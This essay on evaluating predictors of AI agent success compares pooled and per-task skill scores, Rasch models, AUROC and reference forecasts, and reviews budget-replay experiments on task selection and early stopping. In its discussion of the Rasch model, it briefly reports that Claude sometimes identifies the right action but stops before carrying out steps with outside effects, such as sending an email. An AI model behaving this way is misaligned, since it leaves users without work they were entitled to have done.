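The first row resembles LiveClawBench, whose models are all recent. Public coding leaderboards include models with a much wider range of abilities. In the results that Ge and colleagues combined, the models range from GPT-3.5, with an estimated ability of −5.0, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 3.7. This helps explain why predicting from an agent's average success rate alone gives 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified. Adding old, weak models to a test set can therefore raise a predictor's pooled AUROC without any change to the predictor.

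The AUROC of 0.826 for task labels would probably be lower if the labels were based only on reading the tasks. Long and colleagues assigned these difficulty labels from the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the 17 models, so the labels contain some of the outcomes they are used to predict. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues nevertheless treat them as independent of the outcomes. For the other 16 models, the labels work like the task averages in the new-agent baseline, except that they come from a single model.

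### What ability and difficulty leave out

A high AUROC for the Rasch model is only weak evidence that ability and difficulty combine by subtraction. Ge and colleagues tried several ways to combine the abilities of a language model and its scaffold. Adding them gave an AUROC of 0.939 on held-out SWE-bench Verified results, and using only the larger of the two gave 0.937. These are very different theories of how a scaffold helps, but AUROC hardly distinguishes them. Ge and colleagues also warn that adding may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

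The Rasch model can't represent specialists, because it assumes that an AI with higher overall ability is more likely to succeed at every task. On LiveClawBench, Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax-M2.7 have nearly the same overall score (68.8 and 68.4), but Claude does better on medium tasks (56.6 compared with 48.9) and worse on hard ones (10.2 compared with 19.5). There are only 19 hard tasks, so this reversal could be chance. But Long and colleagues describe a plausible cause of such differences. They found that Claude sometimes works out the right action but stops before doing anything with outside effects, such as sending an email. Its chance of success would then depend on both the task's difficulty and whether the task requires such an action.

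Models with similar accuracy often answer differently. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with more than 60% accuracy disagree on 16% to 38% of questions in MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper attributes this to systematic differences between models. However, two identical models, each with an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly, would differ in correctness on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of questions. Separating lasting differences from chance would require repeated answers from each model.

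It is unclear how many abilities a better statistical model would need. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) estimate that the six scores on one widely used leaderboard behave like about two independent measurements. They treat their measure as an upper bound because data that record only success or failure inflate the apparent number of dimensions. Krsteski and colleagues kept a single ability but let some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. This barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.99), but both versions could still miss what a particular model is good at.

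A task's fitted difficulty also doesn't show why it is hard. Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for tasks whose fitted difficulty is far from the predicted one. Agents solved one Django task, django-14725, only 9% of the time, and an OpenAI audit had found that its description left out necessary information. They solved another, django-11451, 72% of the time, and the audit had noted that models may have seen its solution in training. As expected, the first was harder than predicted and the second easier. But the predictor gave both tasks the same, nearly average difficulty, so comparing fitted and predicted difficulty adds almost nothing to the success rates in these two cases.

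The Rasch model gives every attempt by the same agent at the same task the same predicted chance of success. When Ge and colleagues counted every attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.0 separately, instead of using majority outcomes, the AUROC of the Rasch model fitted to all the data fell by about 0.02.

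## Which baseline should a skill score use?

The difficulty-only predictor forecasts 0.9 for one Django task and 0.1 for the other. Its Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting the overall success rate, so its skill against the overall rate is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. Its skill against per-task rates is 0, because its forecasts are the same as each task's own success rate.

With each task as a bin, Murphy's decomposition splits the overall uncertainty of 0.25 into the average uncertainty within tasks (0.09) and the variance of success rates between tasks (0.16). Using the overall success rate as the reference gives the predictor credit for the variance between tasks, which produces the skill of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

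### Two islands without forecasters

Weather forecasters have the same problem when they pool forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands where forecasters can know nothing beyond each island's climate. The daily maximum temperature has a mean of α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. The event to forecast is a maximum above zero. Each forecast is the share of 100 random draws from the island's climate that are above zero, so it contains no information about that day.

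Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each value of α and scored the two islands together. The reported skill grew as the difference between the islands' climates increased. The table shows the expected scores for a forecaster who states each island's exact probability every day.

| α | Chance of the event on each island | Skill against the overall rate | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
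| 0.5 | 69% and 31% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 84% and 16% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 98% and 2% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The two Django tasks correspond to an α of about 1.28.

The false skill also makes real improvements harder to see. Suppose a monitor lowers the Brier score on both Django tasks by a fifth, from 0.09 to 0.072. Its skill rises from 0 to 0.20 against per-task rates, but only from 0.64 to 0.71 against the overall rate.

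Hamill and Juras found a large effect in real forecasts too. They examined forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States, for January and February of 1979 to 2003. They used the equitable threat score, which measures how often yes-or-no forecasts of an event are right after subtracting the hits expected by chance. The score was 0.415 when they pooled all locations. When they divided the locations into six categories by how often it rained and scored each category separately, the scores averaged about 0.28.

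This score isn't a Brier skill score, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to success predictors. Some of the gap comes from weighting, because the forecasts did better in rainy places, which counted more in the pooled score.

In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras consider the objection that a pooled score is correct if the reference climate combines all the locations. They agree with the arithmetic but argue against using that reference, because the local climate is known and should be part of the forecast. For AI models, this argument is strongest when earlier attempts have already shown how hard each task is.

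### Three ways to combine groups

Hamill and Juras compare three formulas for a skill score over several groups. Let w_k be group k's share of all attempts, b_k its success rate, and B_k the predictor's Brier score on that group. B is the predictor's Brier score over all attempts, and b is the overall success rate.

Pooled reference: 1 − B / (b(1 − b))

Averaged reference: 1 − B / Σ w_k b_k(1 − b_k)

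Average of group skills: Σ w_k × (1 − B_k / (b_k(1 − b_k)))

On the two islands, the averaged reference and the average of group skills both correctly give zero skill. The two methods can differ if a predictor is more skilful on some groups than others. Suppose the predictor has a skill of 0.4 on a task with a 50% success rate and no skill on a task with a 2% success rate, with equally many attempts at each. Its Brier scores are 0.15 on the first task and 0.0196 on the second.

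| Formula | Calculation | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reference | 1 − 0.0848 / 0.1924 | 0.56 |
| Averaged reference | 1 − 0.0848 / 0.1348 | 0.37 |
| Average of group skills | (0.4 + 0) / 2 | 0.20 |

The pooled reference gives a higher skill score than the predictor has on either task. The averaged reference removes this false skill, but it still weights each task by its uncertainty, b_k(1 − b_k). The uncertainty is 0.25 for the first task and 0.0196 for the second, so the first task gets 93% of the weight.

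A second island experiment by Hamill and Juras shows the effect of this weighting. This time both islands had a mean temperature of zero, and the event was a temperature above 2. Forecasts for one island were useless, while those for the other had a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperature. Hamill and Juras then made temperatures on the second island more variable, which raised the frequency of the event there from 3% of days to 26%. The combined equitable threat score rose from 0.19 to 0.50, even though the second island's own score rose only from 0.42 to 0.53 and the first island's stayed at zero. They note that, for the Brier skill score, the average of group skills would fix this problem but the averaged reference would not.

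The average of group skills is easier to interpret because it describes performance on a typical task when tasks have equal numbers of attempts. But one task with low uncertainty can dominate the average. If the predictor had forecast 0.2 for every attempt at the 2% task, its Brier score there would be 0.052 and its skill −1.65. The average of group skills would fall to −0.63, while the skill against the averaged reference would still be 0.25.

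On a task that a model always or never solves, b_k(1 − b_k) is zero and the group's skill is undefined. This happens for more than 70% of model-task combinations in the three collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used for their main analyses. If an analyst leaves these combinations out, the score describes only tasks with mixed outcomes. The averaged reference can include them. They add nothing to the denominator, but the predictor's errors on them still lower the score.

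For most agent data, the averaged reference is therefore more practical, provided readers know that tasks with success rates near 50% count most. Another option is to group tasks with similar success rates into a few bands, as Hamill and Juras did with rainfall, so that no denominator is close to zero. Each band needs enough attempts to give a reliable score, as the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research advises for any division of the data. Tasks within a band can still differ enough in difficulty to produce some false skill.

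Hamill and Juras also suggest changing the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example by forecasting whether the temperature will exceed each island's own median. On a benchmark that gives partial credit, a predictor could forecast whether a run will beat the model's median score on that task. This may not be what the user wants to know, and the change isn't possible when a task is only passed or failed.

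### A ladder of references

For AI models, the reference can range from a single success rate for all attempts to a separate forecast for each combination of model and task. Suppose a strong model solves easy tasks 90% of the time and hard tasks 50% of the time, while a weak model solves them 50% and 10% of the time. These rates fit the Rasch model exactly. With equally many attempts in each of the four combinations, a predictor with a Brier score of 0.19 would have the following skill against different references.

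| Reference forecast | Brier score of the reference | Skill of the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Each model's success rate | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Each task's success rate | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Ability plus difficulty | 0.17 | −0.12 |

Beating the overall success rate shows that the predictor uses some information related to success, but that information might be only the identity of the model. Beating each model's own success rate shows that the predictor also uses information about the tasks or the individual runs. A predictor must meet at least this second standard to be useful for deciding which tasks to give a particular model.

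A predictor can beat each task's average success rate only if it uses information about the models or the runs. If the data contain only one attempt per task, the baseline can instead be each model's success rate on each benchmark.

The predictor in the table beats the model rates and the task rates, but a Rasch model that knew both the model's ability and the task's difficulty would do better. To beat that baseline, the predictor would need information that the Rasch model leaves out, such as a model's particular strengths or the state of the current run. The most demanding baseline is the model's true success rate on the same task, which already includes any particular strengths, so a predictor can beat it only by using information about the run itself.

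A reference based on ability and difficulty can be simple. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on estimating how long tasks take people, includes a baseline that uses the log-odds of each model's average success rate for ability and of each task's success rate for difficulty. In the example above, adding the two log-odds gives the strong model an 84% chance on easy tasks, compared with the true 90%, and exactly 50% on hard tasks. This reference has a Brier score of 0.172, close to the ideal 0.17. If the overall success rate were not 50%, its log-odds would have to be subtracted once from the sum, because both averages already reflect it.

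A predictor can also have useful information and still score worse than a reference because its probabilities are badly calibrated. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* separates calibration from information. Reliability is the predictor's Brier score minus the score it would have after recalibration, and resolution is the reference's Brier score minus that recalibrated score. The reference can be something other than the overall success rate.

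For example, forecasting 0.7 and 0.3 for the two Django tasks gives a Brier score of 0.13, which is a skill of −0.44 against per-task rates. Recalibration would change the forecasts to 0.9 and 0.1 and lower the score to 0.09, so reliability is 0.04. Resolution is 0.16 against the overall rate but 0 against per-task rates. The forecasts distinguish the two tasks as well as the per-task rates do, so the negative skill comes entirely from poor calibration.

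### Agent runs with and without task history

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues published Brier scores that make it possible to apply two of these references to real agents. Their data cover 6,727 LiveClawBench runs across 2,269 model-task combinations. One predictor used only task history, meaning the same model's results in its other runs of the same task. Another used only the complete current run, and a third used both.

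About 58.2% of runs in the collection failed, so forecasting the overall rate every time would score about 0.582 × 0.418 = 0.243.

| Information used | Brier score | Skill against the overall rate | Skill against task history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task history | 0.103 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Current run | 0.211 | 0.13 | −1.05 |
| Both | 0.103 | 0.58 | about 0 |

The predictor that used both task history and the current run has a skill of 0.58 relative to the overall rate, which would look strong if that rate were the only baseline. Task history alone has the same skill, so adding the current run did not measurably improve the Brier score.

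The skill of −1.05 shows that the current run is a much worse basis for a forecast than task history, but the run could still contain information that task history lacks. The comparison in the last row is a better test of this because it shows whether adding the run to task history improves the forecast.

Adding the current run to task history does slightly improve log loss, which is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. Log loss was 0.350 for task history alone, 0.606 for the current run alone and 0.340 for both. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use a skill score based on log loss, McFadden's pseudo-R², which is one minus the ratio of the predictor's log loss to the reference's. By this measure, the combined predictor has a skill of 0.50 against the overall rate and 0.03 against task history.

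Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score. If an attempt succeeds, changing its forecast from 0.01 to 0.1 halves the log loss from 4.6 to 2.3 but lowers the squared error only from 0.98 to 0.81. The current run may therefore have helped by correcting a few overconfident forecasts, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

### Estimating the reference rates

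In these data, a task's history is only about two other runs, which is very little for estimating a success rate. How that rate is estimated greatly affects the reference's score. Of the 2,269 model-task combinations, 488 had both successes and failures. If each combination had exactly three runs, close to the actual average, the references would score approximately as follows.

| Forecast for each run | Approximate Brier score |
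|---|---|
| Success rate over all three runs, including the one being scored | 0.048 |
| True success rate | 0.072 |
| Rate over the other two runs, moved towards the overall average | 0.101 |
| Rate over the other two runs | 0.108 |
| Overall success rate | 0.243 |

The first row has the best score because each forecast uses the outcome it is meant to predict. With k attempts per task, this lowers the expected Brier score to (k − 1)/k of the score from forecasting the true rates, or two thirds for k = 3. Hamill and Juras warn that such a reference makes real forecasts look less skilful than they are. Even the predictor based on task history would have a skill of about −1.2 against it.

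The leave-one-out rate, which uses only the other attempts at a task, avoids this problem but adds noise. With m other attempts, its expected Brier score is (m + 1)/m times that of the true rate, which is 1.5 times for two attempts and 1.1 times for ten. It is therefore a fair reference for an overall Brier score if readers know how many attempts it uses, though it distorts the within-task AUROC.

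Because of this noise, a predictor could also beat the published task-history forecast by a wide margin just by estimating difficulty better. A predictor that used every true success rate, but no information about individual runs, would score 0.072, so its skill against that forecast would be 1 − 0.072/0.103 = 0.30. Its skill against the overall rate would be about 0.7, which agrees with the estimate by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues that about 70% of the variation in outcomes lies between model-task combinations.

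### Moving rates towards the average

Two failures in two attempts don't show that a model will always fail. A better estimate, called a shrinkage estimate, moves the observed rate part of the way towards the overall average:

Estimated rate = (successes + c × b) / (m + c)

The constant c acts like c imaginary attempts that succeed at the average rate. The value that minimizes squared error is the average of b_k(1 − b_k) divided by the variance of b_k, both computed from the true rates. When tasks differ greatly in difficulty, c is small, so even a few real attempts strongly affect the estimate. When tasks are similar, c is large and the estimate stays close to the average.

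For the LiveClawBench runs, c is about 0.072/0.172 = 0.42. The estimated success rates are 0.07 after two failures, 0.49 after one success and one failure, and 0.90 after two successes. These estimates lower the reference's expected Brier score from 0.108 to 0.101, close to the published 0.103 for task history. The published forecasts must also have avoided false certainty somehow, because a forecast of 0 for a successful run would have made the log loss infinite.

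Too much shrinkage can be worse than none. A common rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 in the same three cases. On these runs, it would score about 0.125, because the model solves most tasks either almost always or almost never.

Weather researchers have long used a similar combination. A *persistence* forecast repeats the latest observation, and a *climatology* forecast gives the long-term average. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* points out that a weighted combination of the two is more accurate than either, and that this result has had little influence on how forecasters choose reference forecasts. With one earlier run per task on LiveClawBench, repeating the last outcome would score about 0.143 and the best combination about 0.122, compared with 0.243 for the overall rate.

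The Rasch model has a similar problem with tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails. Without further assumptions, the best-fitting difficulty for such a task is infinite. Krsteski and Meyer avoid this by giving every ability and difficulty a prior distribution centred on zero, which pulls extreme estimates towards zero, most strongly for tasks with few results.

### New tasks and new models

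When a model hasn't attempted a task, a reference forecast can't use its success rate on that task, but it can use another model's results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues do this to decide which tasks an agent should attempt first, and the same estimate could serve as a reference forecast. If the other model solved a task in eight of ten runs, they start with 1 + 8 = 9 imaginary successes and 1 + 2 = 3 imaginary failures, which implies a success rate of 9/12 = 0.75. In their collection with ten runs per task, the two models' success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across tasks.

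A high correlation doesn't mean the rates are equal. If the new model is weaker, the borrowed rates will be too high on average, so the reference will be too easy to beat. Adjusting for the difference in ability would correct much of this.

If no model has attempted the task, the baseline has to be the model's average success rate or a forecast based on the task itself. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues' task-based forecasts had an AUROC of 0.786 when a language model rated only the problem statement, and 0.845 when it could also see the repository, tests and reference solution. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.82 on the same attempts would beat the first baseline but not the second.

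*It's the Problem, Not the Path* acknowledges a similar limit on its question-only baseline, which uses simple features of the text. A probe on the model's activations before it starts writing would be a stronger baseline. Difficulty forecasts are weaker still on unfamiliar benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer report a rank correlation of 0.225 there, which corresponds to roughly 5% of the variation in difficulty within a benchmark, so beating such a forecast is weak evidence that a predictor has learned anything from the run.

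A new agent's ability is unknown, so Ge and colleagues estimate it from the agent's language model and scaffold, with an average error of 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified. If the agent would solve a task half the time, overestimating its ability by that much raises the forecast to 69%. Testing the agent on about ten randomly chosen tasks gave an equally accurate estimate, and after about 40 tasks the initial estimate from the model and scaffold made little difference.

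### Checking that no skill scores zero

Hamill and Juras advise forecasters to check that a no-skill forecast scores zero before they use a skill score for anything else. For a success predictor, this means choosing a no-skill forecast, such as one based only on each task's success rate, and scoring it with the same code and data as the predictor.

On the two Django tasks, the check would give 0.64 with the pooled reference and so show the false skill. It can also show when a reference understates skill. Suppose the no-skill forecast for each LiveClawBench run is the rate over the other two runs, but the reference includes the run being scored. The check would then give 1 − 0.108/0.048 = −1.25, so a predictor with real skill could easily get a negative score.

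No single no-skill score works for every forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that a proper score that averages over individual forecasts cannot give all constant forecasts the same expected score. A predictor may therefore beat random probabilities and still score worse than a well-chosen constant forecast. They suggest requiring a predictor to beat the best possible unskilled forecast.

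They also describe correcting for forecasts based on only a few simulations by building the reference from the same number of random draws. The equivalent for task history is to give the reference as many earlier attempts as the predictor has. If a predictor uses ten earlier attempts at each task and its reference uses two, the predictor can show positive skill without detecting anything about the current run.

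## When is the pooled score the right one?

A skill score against per-task success rates gives no credit for telling easy tasks from hard ones. That suits someone who wants to know whether a particular run is going wrong. Someone deciding which tasks to give a model needs the pooled score, which does give that credit, because they want to predict the differences between tasks.

### Which comparison each decision needs

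| Decision | Attempts to compare | Reference to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to give a model, or where to spend a budget | Same model, different tasks | The model's average success rate |
| Whether to stop a run, or which of several answers to keep | Same model, same task | The model's success rate on that task |
| Which model to use for a task | Different models, same task | The best model overall |
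| Which finished attempts a person should check | All attempts awaiting review | What the reviewer already knows about the tasks and models |

For one model on a large benchmark, nearly all success-failure pairs come from different tasks, so pooled AUROC suits the first decision. It also suits the last decision if the test set has the same mix of tasks and models as the work awaiting review. A reviewer who can check only a tenth of the attempts wants to check the ones most likely to have failed, whether because the task was hard, the model was weak or the run went badly.

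A pooled score can still be misleading when the goal is to choose tasks. Training raised the early pooled AUROC of all four of Hathidara's agents but didn't improve the choice of tasks. The untrained agent succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks in the half where its early confidence was highest, and the trained agents succeeded on 34.9% to 36.2% of theirs.

Using a difficulty-only predictor to decide when to retry can be counterproductive. On the two Django tasks, it would flag django-10973, where nine of the ten failures occur but a retry works about one time in ten, and miss the failure on django-10914, which a retry would probably fix. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* makes this argument with the same success rates.

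### Choosing between answers

In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues had nine models answer each question several times, then took a vote weighted by the model's confidence in each answer. They compared four ways of measuring confidence. The last column shows how many fewer answers a weighted vote with ten answers needed than an unweighted vote of equal accuracy.

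| Measure of confidence | Brier score | Within-question AUROC | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, yes or no | 0.187 | 0.522 | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.173 | 0.561 | 30% |
| Probability of the generated text | 0.192 | 0.590 | 31% |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is right | 0.182 | 0.623 | 46% |

The second method had the best Brier score but saved 30%, while another method saved 46%. The yes-or-no rating had the lowest calibration error but saved the least. Within-question AUROC ranked the methods correctly by how much they saved, though there were only four methods and the middle two saved almost the same amount.

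A model's certainty can help decide both how many answers to generate and how to weight them, if each decision uses certainty from the right part of the answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues used certainty at the start of answers to decide how many to generate. They stopped once 32 answers had begun with high certainty, or after 256 in total, so harder questions tended to get more answers. This cut token use by 82% compared with always generating 256, while majority-vote accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.4%. Weighting the votes by certainty near the end of each answer then raised accuracy to 79.5%.

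### Choosing between models

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* examines seven recent models that each attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once. The best model solved 76.8% of the tasks, and 86.8% were solved by at least one model. Much of this ten-point gap could come from having more attempts rather than from choosing the right model for each task. If model A solves every task with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6, at least one of them succeeds 88% of the time, but running A twice produces at least one success 91% of the time.

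A predictor that used the issue text to choose a model for each task gained 0.41 percentage points over always using the best single model (interval −1.83 to 2.85). The right test of such a predictor is therefore its gain over that model, with the same number of attempts.

AUROC on pairs from different models at the same task can also mislead. Ranking these pairs only by which model was better overall gave an AUROC of 0.72, while predictors given the first 20 steps of each run scored about 0.61. Those predictors ranked only 42% of pairs correctly when the weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed. They were mostly detecting which model was stronger, which a user choosing between models already knows.

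### Replaying runs with a fixed budget

In October 2026, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether choosing tasks or stopping bad runs makes better use of a limited token budget. They replayed the recorded runs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2 from Latent Programming Horizons. A policy picks a task, draws one of that task's runs at random and subtracts the tokens that run used from the budget. If the run succeeded, the task leaves the pool. The goal is to solve as many tasks as possible before the budget runs out.

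They compared several policies:

- Taking turns gives each unsolved task an attempt in order.
- A fixed ranking starts with the tasks that have the highest success rate per token, using the other model's success rates.
- Thompson sampling also starts from the other model's results but updates its estimates after every attempt. At each step, it draws a plausible success rate for each task and picks the task with the highest drawn rate per token.
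- An ideal policy knows the true success rates from the start.

With 2 million tokens, the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were as follows.

| Policy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Taking turns | 53.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 162.0 |
| Fixed ranking | 166.6 |
| Ideal policy | 172.9 |

Every policy except taking turns was also given the average cost of each task, so some of the gain may come from choosing cheap tasks rather than from predicting difficulty. On SWE-rebench, where both versions of Thompson sampling used the costs, the version that started with no information about difficulty solved 52.5 tasks, while the version that started from other models' results solved 46.1. Starting from other models' success rates can therefore hurt performance if the models or settings are too different.

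Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested early stopping on the Laguna-XS.2 runs with a monitor, their rebuilt version of Automata, that scored each run after five turns. They set its alarm threshold on half of the tasks and tested it on the other 250. With the monitor added, Thompson sampling solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, but every interval for the difference included zero. Stopping runs early without choosing tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling and no more than taking turns did.

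### How good a monitor would have to be

They then simulated monitors with different levels of skill. Early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens, and 0.84 with 10 million. Real monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 this early in a run. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did at 25 million.

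A simplified calculation shows why choosing easy tasks leaves less for a monitor to do. Suppose a monitor acts a fifth of the way through a run, all runs cost the same, and an equally promising run can always replace a stopped one. If the model succeeds with probability q, stopping increases successes per token only when

share of failures stopped / share of successes stopped > (1 − 0.8q) / (0.8 × (1 − q))

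The right-hand side is 1.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 3.5 when it succeeds 90% of the time. A policy with a small budget mostly attempts tasks the model can do, so few runs fail and each false alarm is likely to discard a successful run.

The replay is limited to recorded runs, and its main evidence comes from two coding collections. It also uses average costs from all of the evaluated model's runs, which no policy would have in advance. The ideal policy uses the same costs, so its small lead doesn't show how well the other policies would do without this information.

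The replay also discards everything a stopped run has produced. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* instead lets the new attempt build on earlier work, since a failing run may still contain useful code edits. This raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch gave 66.8%. A monitor that falls below the replay's thresholds may therefore still be worth having if the next attempt can reuse the stopped run's work.

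Other interventions can make agents less successful. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), an agent succeeded on 18.9% of tasks without intervention, and on 8.9% to 14.5% when a failure predictor triggered interventions. In an example from another benchmark, an agent had the right answer immediately but abandoned it after three interventions.

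### Should difficulty count as skill?

Scoring against per-task references gives a skill score of 0 to a predictor that identifies only which tasks are hard. One objection is that this makes the predictor look worthless, even though knowing which tasks are hard is useful. The counterargument is that a simple baseline often provides the same information, in which case the user gains nothing from the predictor.

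Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, measured how much this information helps. The small language model Pythia-1.4B attempted 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem and an automatic check of each answer. Taking turns solved 14% of the problems. Thompson sampling solved 27% when it started from the past results of a related model. Without those results, it did no better than taking turns. Bae then added noise to those results, which lowered their rank correlation with the true success rates.

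| Rank correlation | Gain over taking turns, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | 12.2 |
| 0.67 | 4.2 |
| 0.42 | 0.6 |
| 0.29 | −0.8 |

Difficulty estimates are therefore useful to the extent that they rank tasks well. But the best estimates came from records of past attempts, which require no extra work if someone has already run the same problems. Estimates from the problem text gained at most 1.7 points on the hardest problem sets.

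Pooled and per-task scoring are right in different situations. A skill score should subtract whatever the user would know without the predictor. If there is a record of past attempts, the user already knows most of how difficulty varies between tasks. If the user knows only the model's average success rate, the pooled score is the right one, because a predictor should get full credit for identifying hard tasks.

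However, a good ranking doesn't guarantee a gain. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using a history with a rank correlation of 0.77 lowered the share of problems solved by 4.2 points. Taking turns already solved 91% of the problems, and using the history took attempts away from the few hard ones that remained.

When attempts must be divided among problems in advance, ranking the problems by predicted success isn't enough to divide them well. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0475 when p is 0.05 or 0.95, so a second attempt helps most on problems of medium difficulty. Dividing the attempts well therefore requires calibrated probabilities, and AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

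### Tasks that nobody has attempted

The pooled score is the right one for new tasks, because they have no success rate to look up and a predictor should get credit for estimating their difficulty. Benchmark designers want to learn how hard tasks are from a predictor like that of Ge and colleagues, and subtracting per-task rates would remove that information.

Even a moderately good forecast may be worthwhile because forecasting takes far fewer tokens than running the tasks. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ten runs of each of 100 tasks would use about 100 million tokens, while their forecasts would use 4 million. Their rank correlation of 0.225 on unfamiliar benchmarks is below the 0.3 to 0.4 at which Thompson sampling broke even for Bae. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the comparison suggests that such forecasts are more useful for screening draft tasks than for dividing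 a budget.

Forecasts should also be tested on the model that will attempt the tasks. When Bae asked Gemini and Claude to judge the difficulty of the MATH problems, their judgments had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.81 with Llama-3-70B's success rates, but only 0.36 to 0.40 with those of the much weaker Pythia models.

Another option is to give more attempts to questions on which the model's first few answers disagree more. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) reports that this improves average accuracy by up to 2.3% over giving every question the same number of attempts, mostly when the budget is only four to eight answers per question.

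### What to report

Whatever the decision, a reader needs the base rate, the number of failures, the pooled and within-group scores, the share of same-task pairs, and the name of the reference forecast. Hathidara's results show why the base rate matters. Training improved the Brier score over all steps from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but much of that improvement came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara points out. Only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts, so always forecasting 5.7% would score 0.054.

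Each use then needs its own main result:

- For choosing tasks, report each model's AUROC across tasks and its Brier skill against the best difficulty information the user already has. For new tasks, exclude any reference that needs past attempts at them.
- For stopping runs or choosing answers, report the within-task AUROC, the number of mixed-outcome tasks, and the result of acting on the scores with the same budget. A monitor's score must use only what an operator could see at that point in a live run.
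- For choosing models, report the gain over always using the best model, measured on attempts that played no part in the choice.

Here is a completed example for stopping runs, using the SWE-rebench results of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Model and data | Qwen3-Coder-480B, 67,074 runs of 6,306 tasks |
| Information used | The first 2 to 20 turns of the run |
| Base rate | 47.9% of runs succeed |
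| Failures | About 34,900 |
| Mixed-outcome tasks | 1,741 |
| Share of same-task pairs | 0.0034% |
| Within-task AUROC | 0.494 to 0.501; every interval includes 0.5 |
| Smallest detectable within-task AUROC | About 0.51 |
| Within-task reference | The task's own success rate: 0.500 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.660 to 0.672 |
| Pooled references | Issue text and repository: 0.616; the model's other runs of the task: 0.974 |

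The smallest detectable value is an estimate that assumes about 11 runs per mixed-outcome task. Because that value is so low, the within-task result is strong evidence that an operator can't use this predictor to decide which runs to stop. The predictor's pooled AUROC is about 0.05 higher than that of the text-based reference, but anyone using it to choose tasks would first have to start a run of every task.
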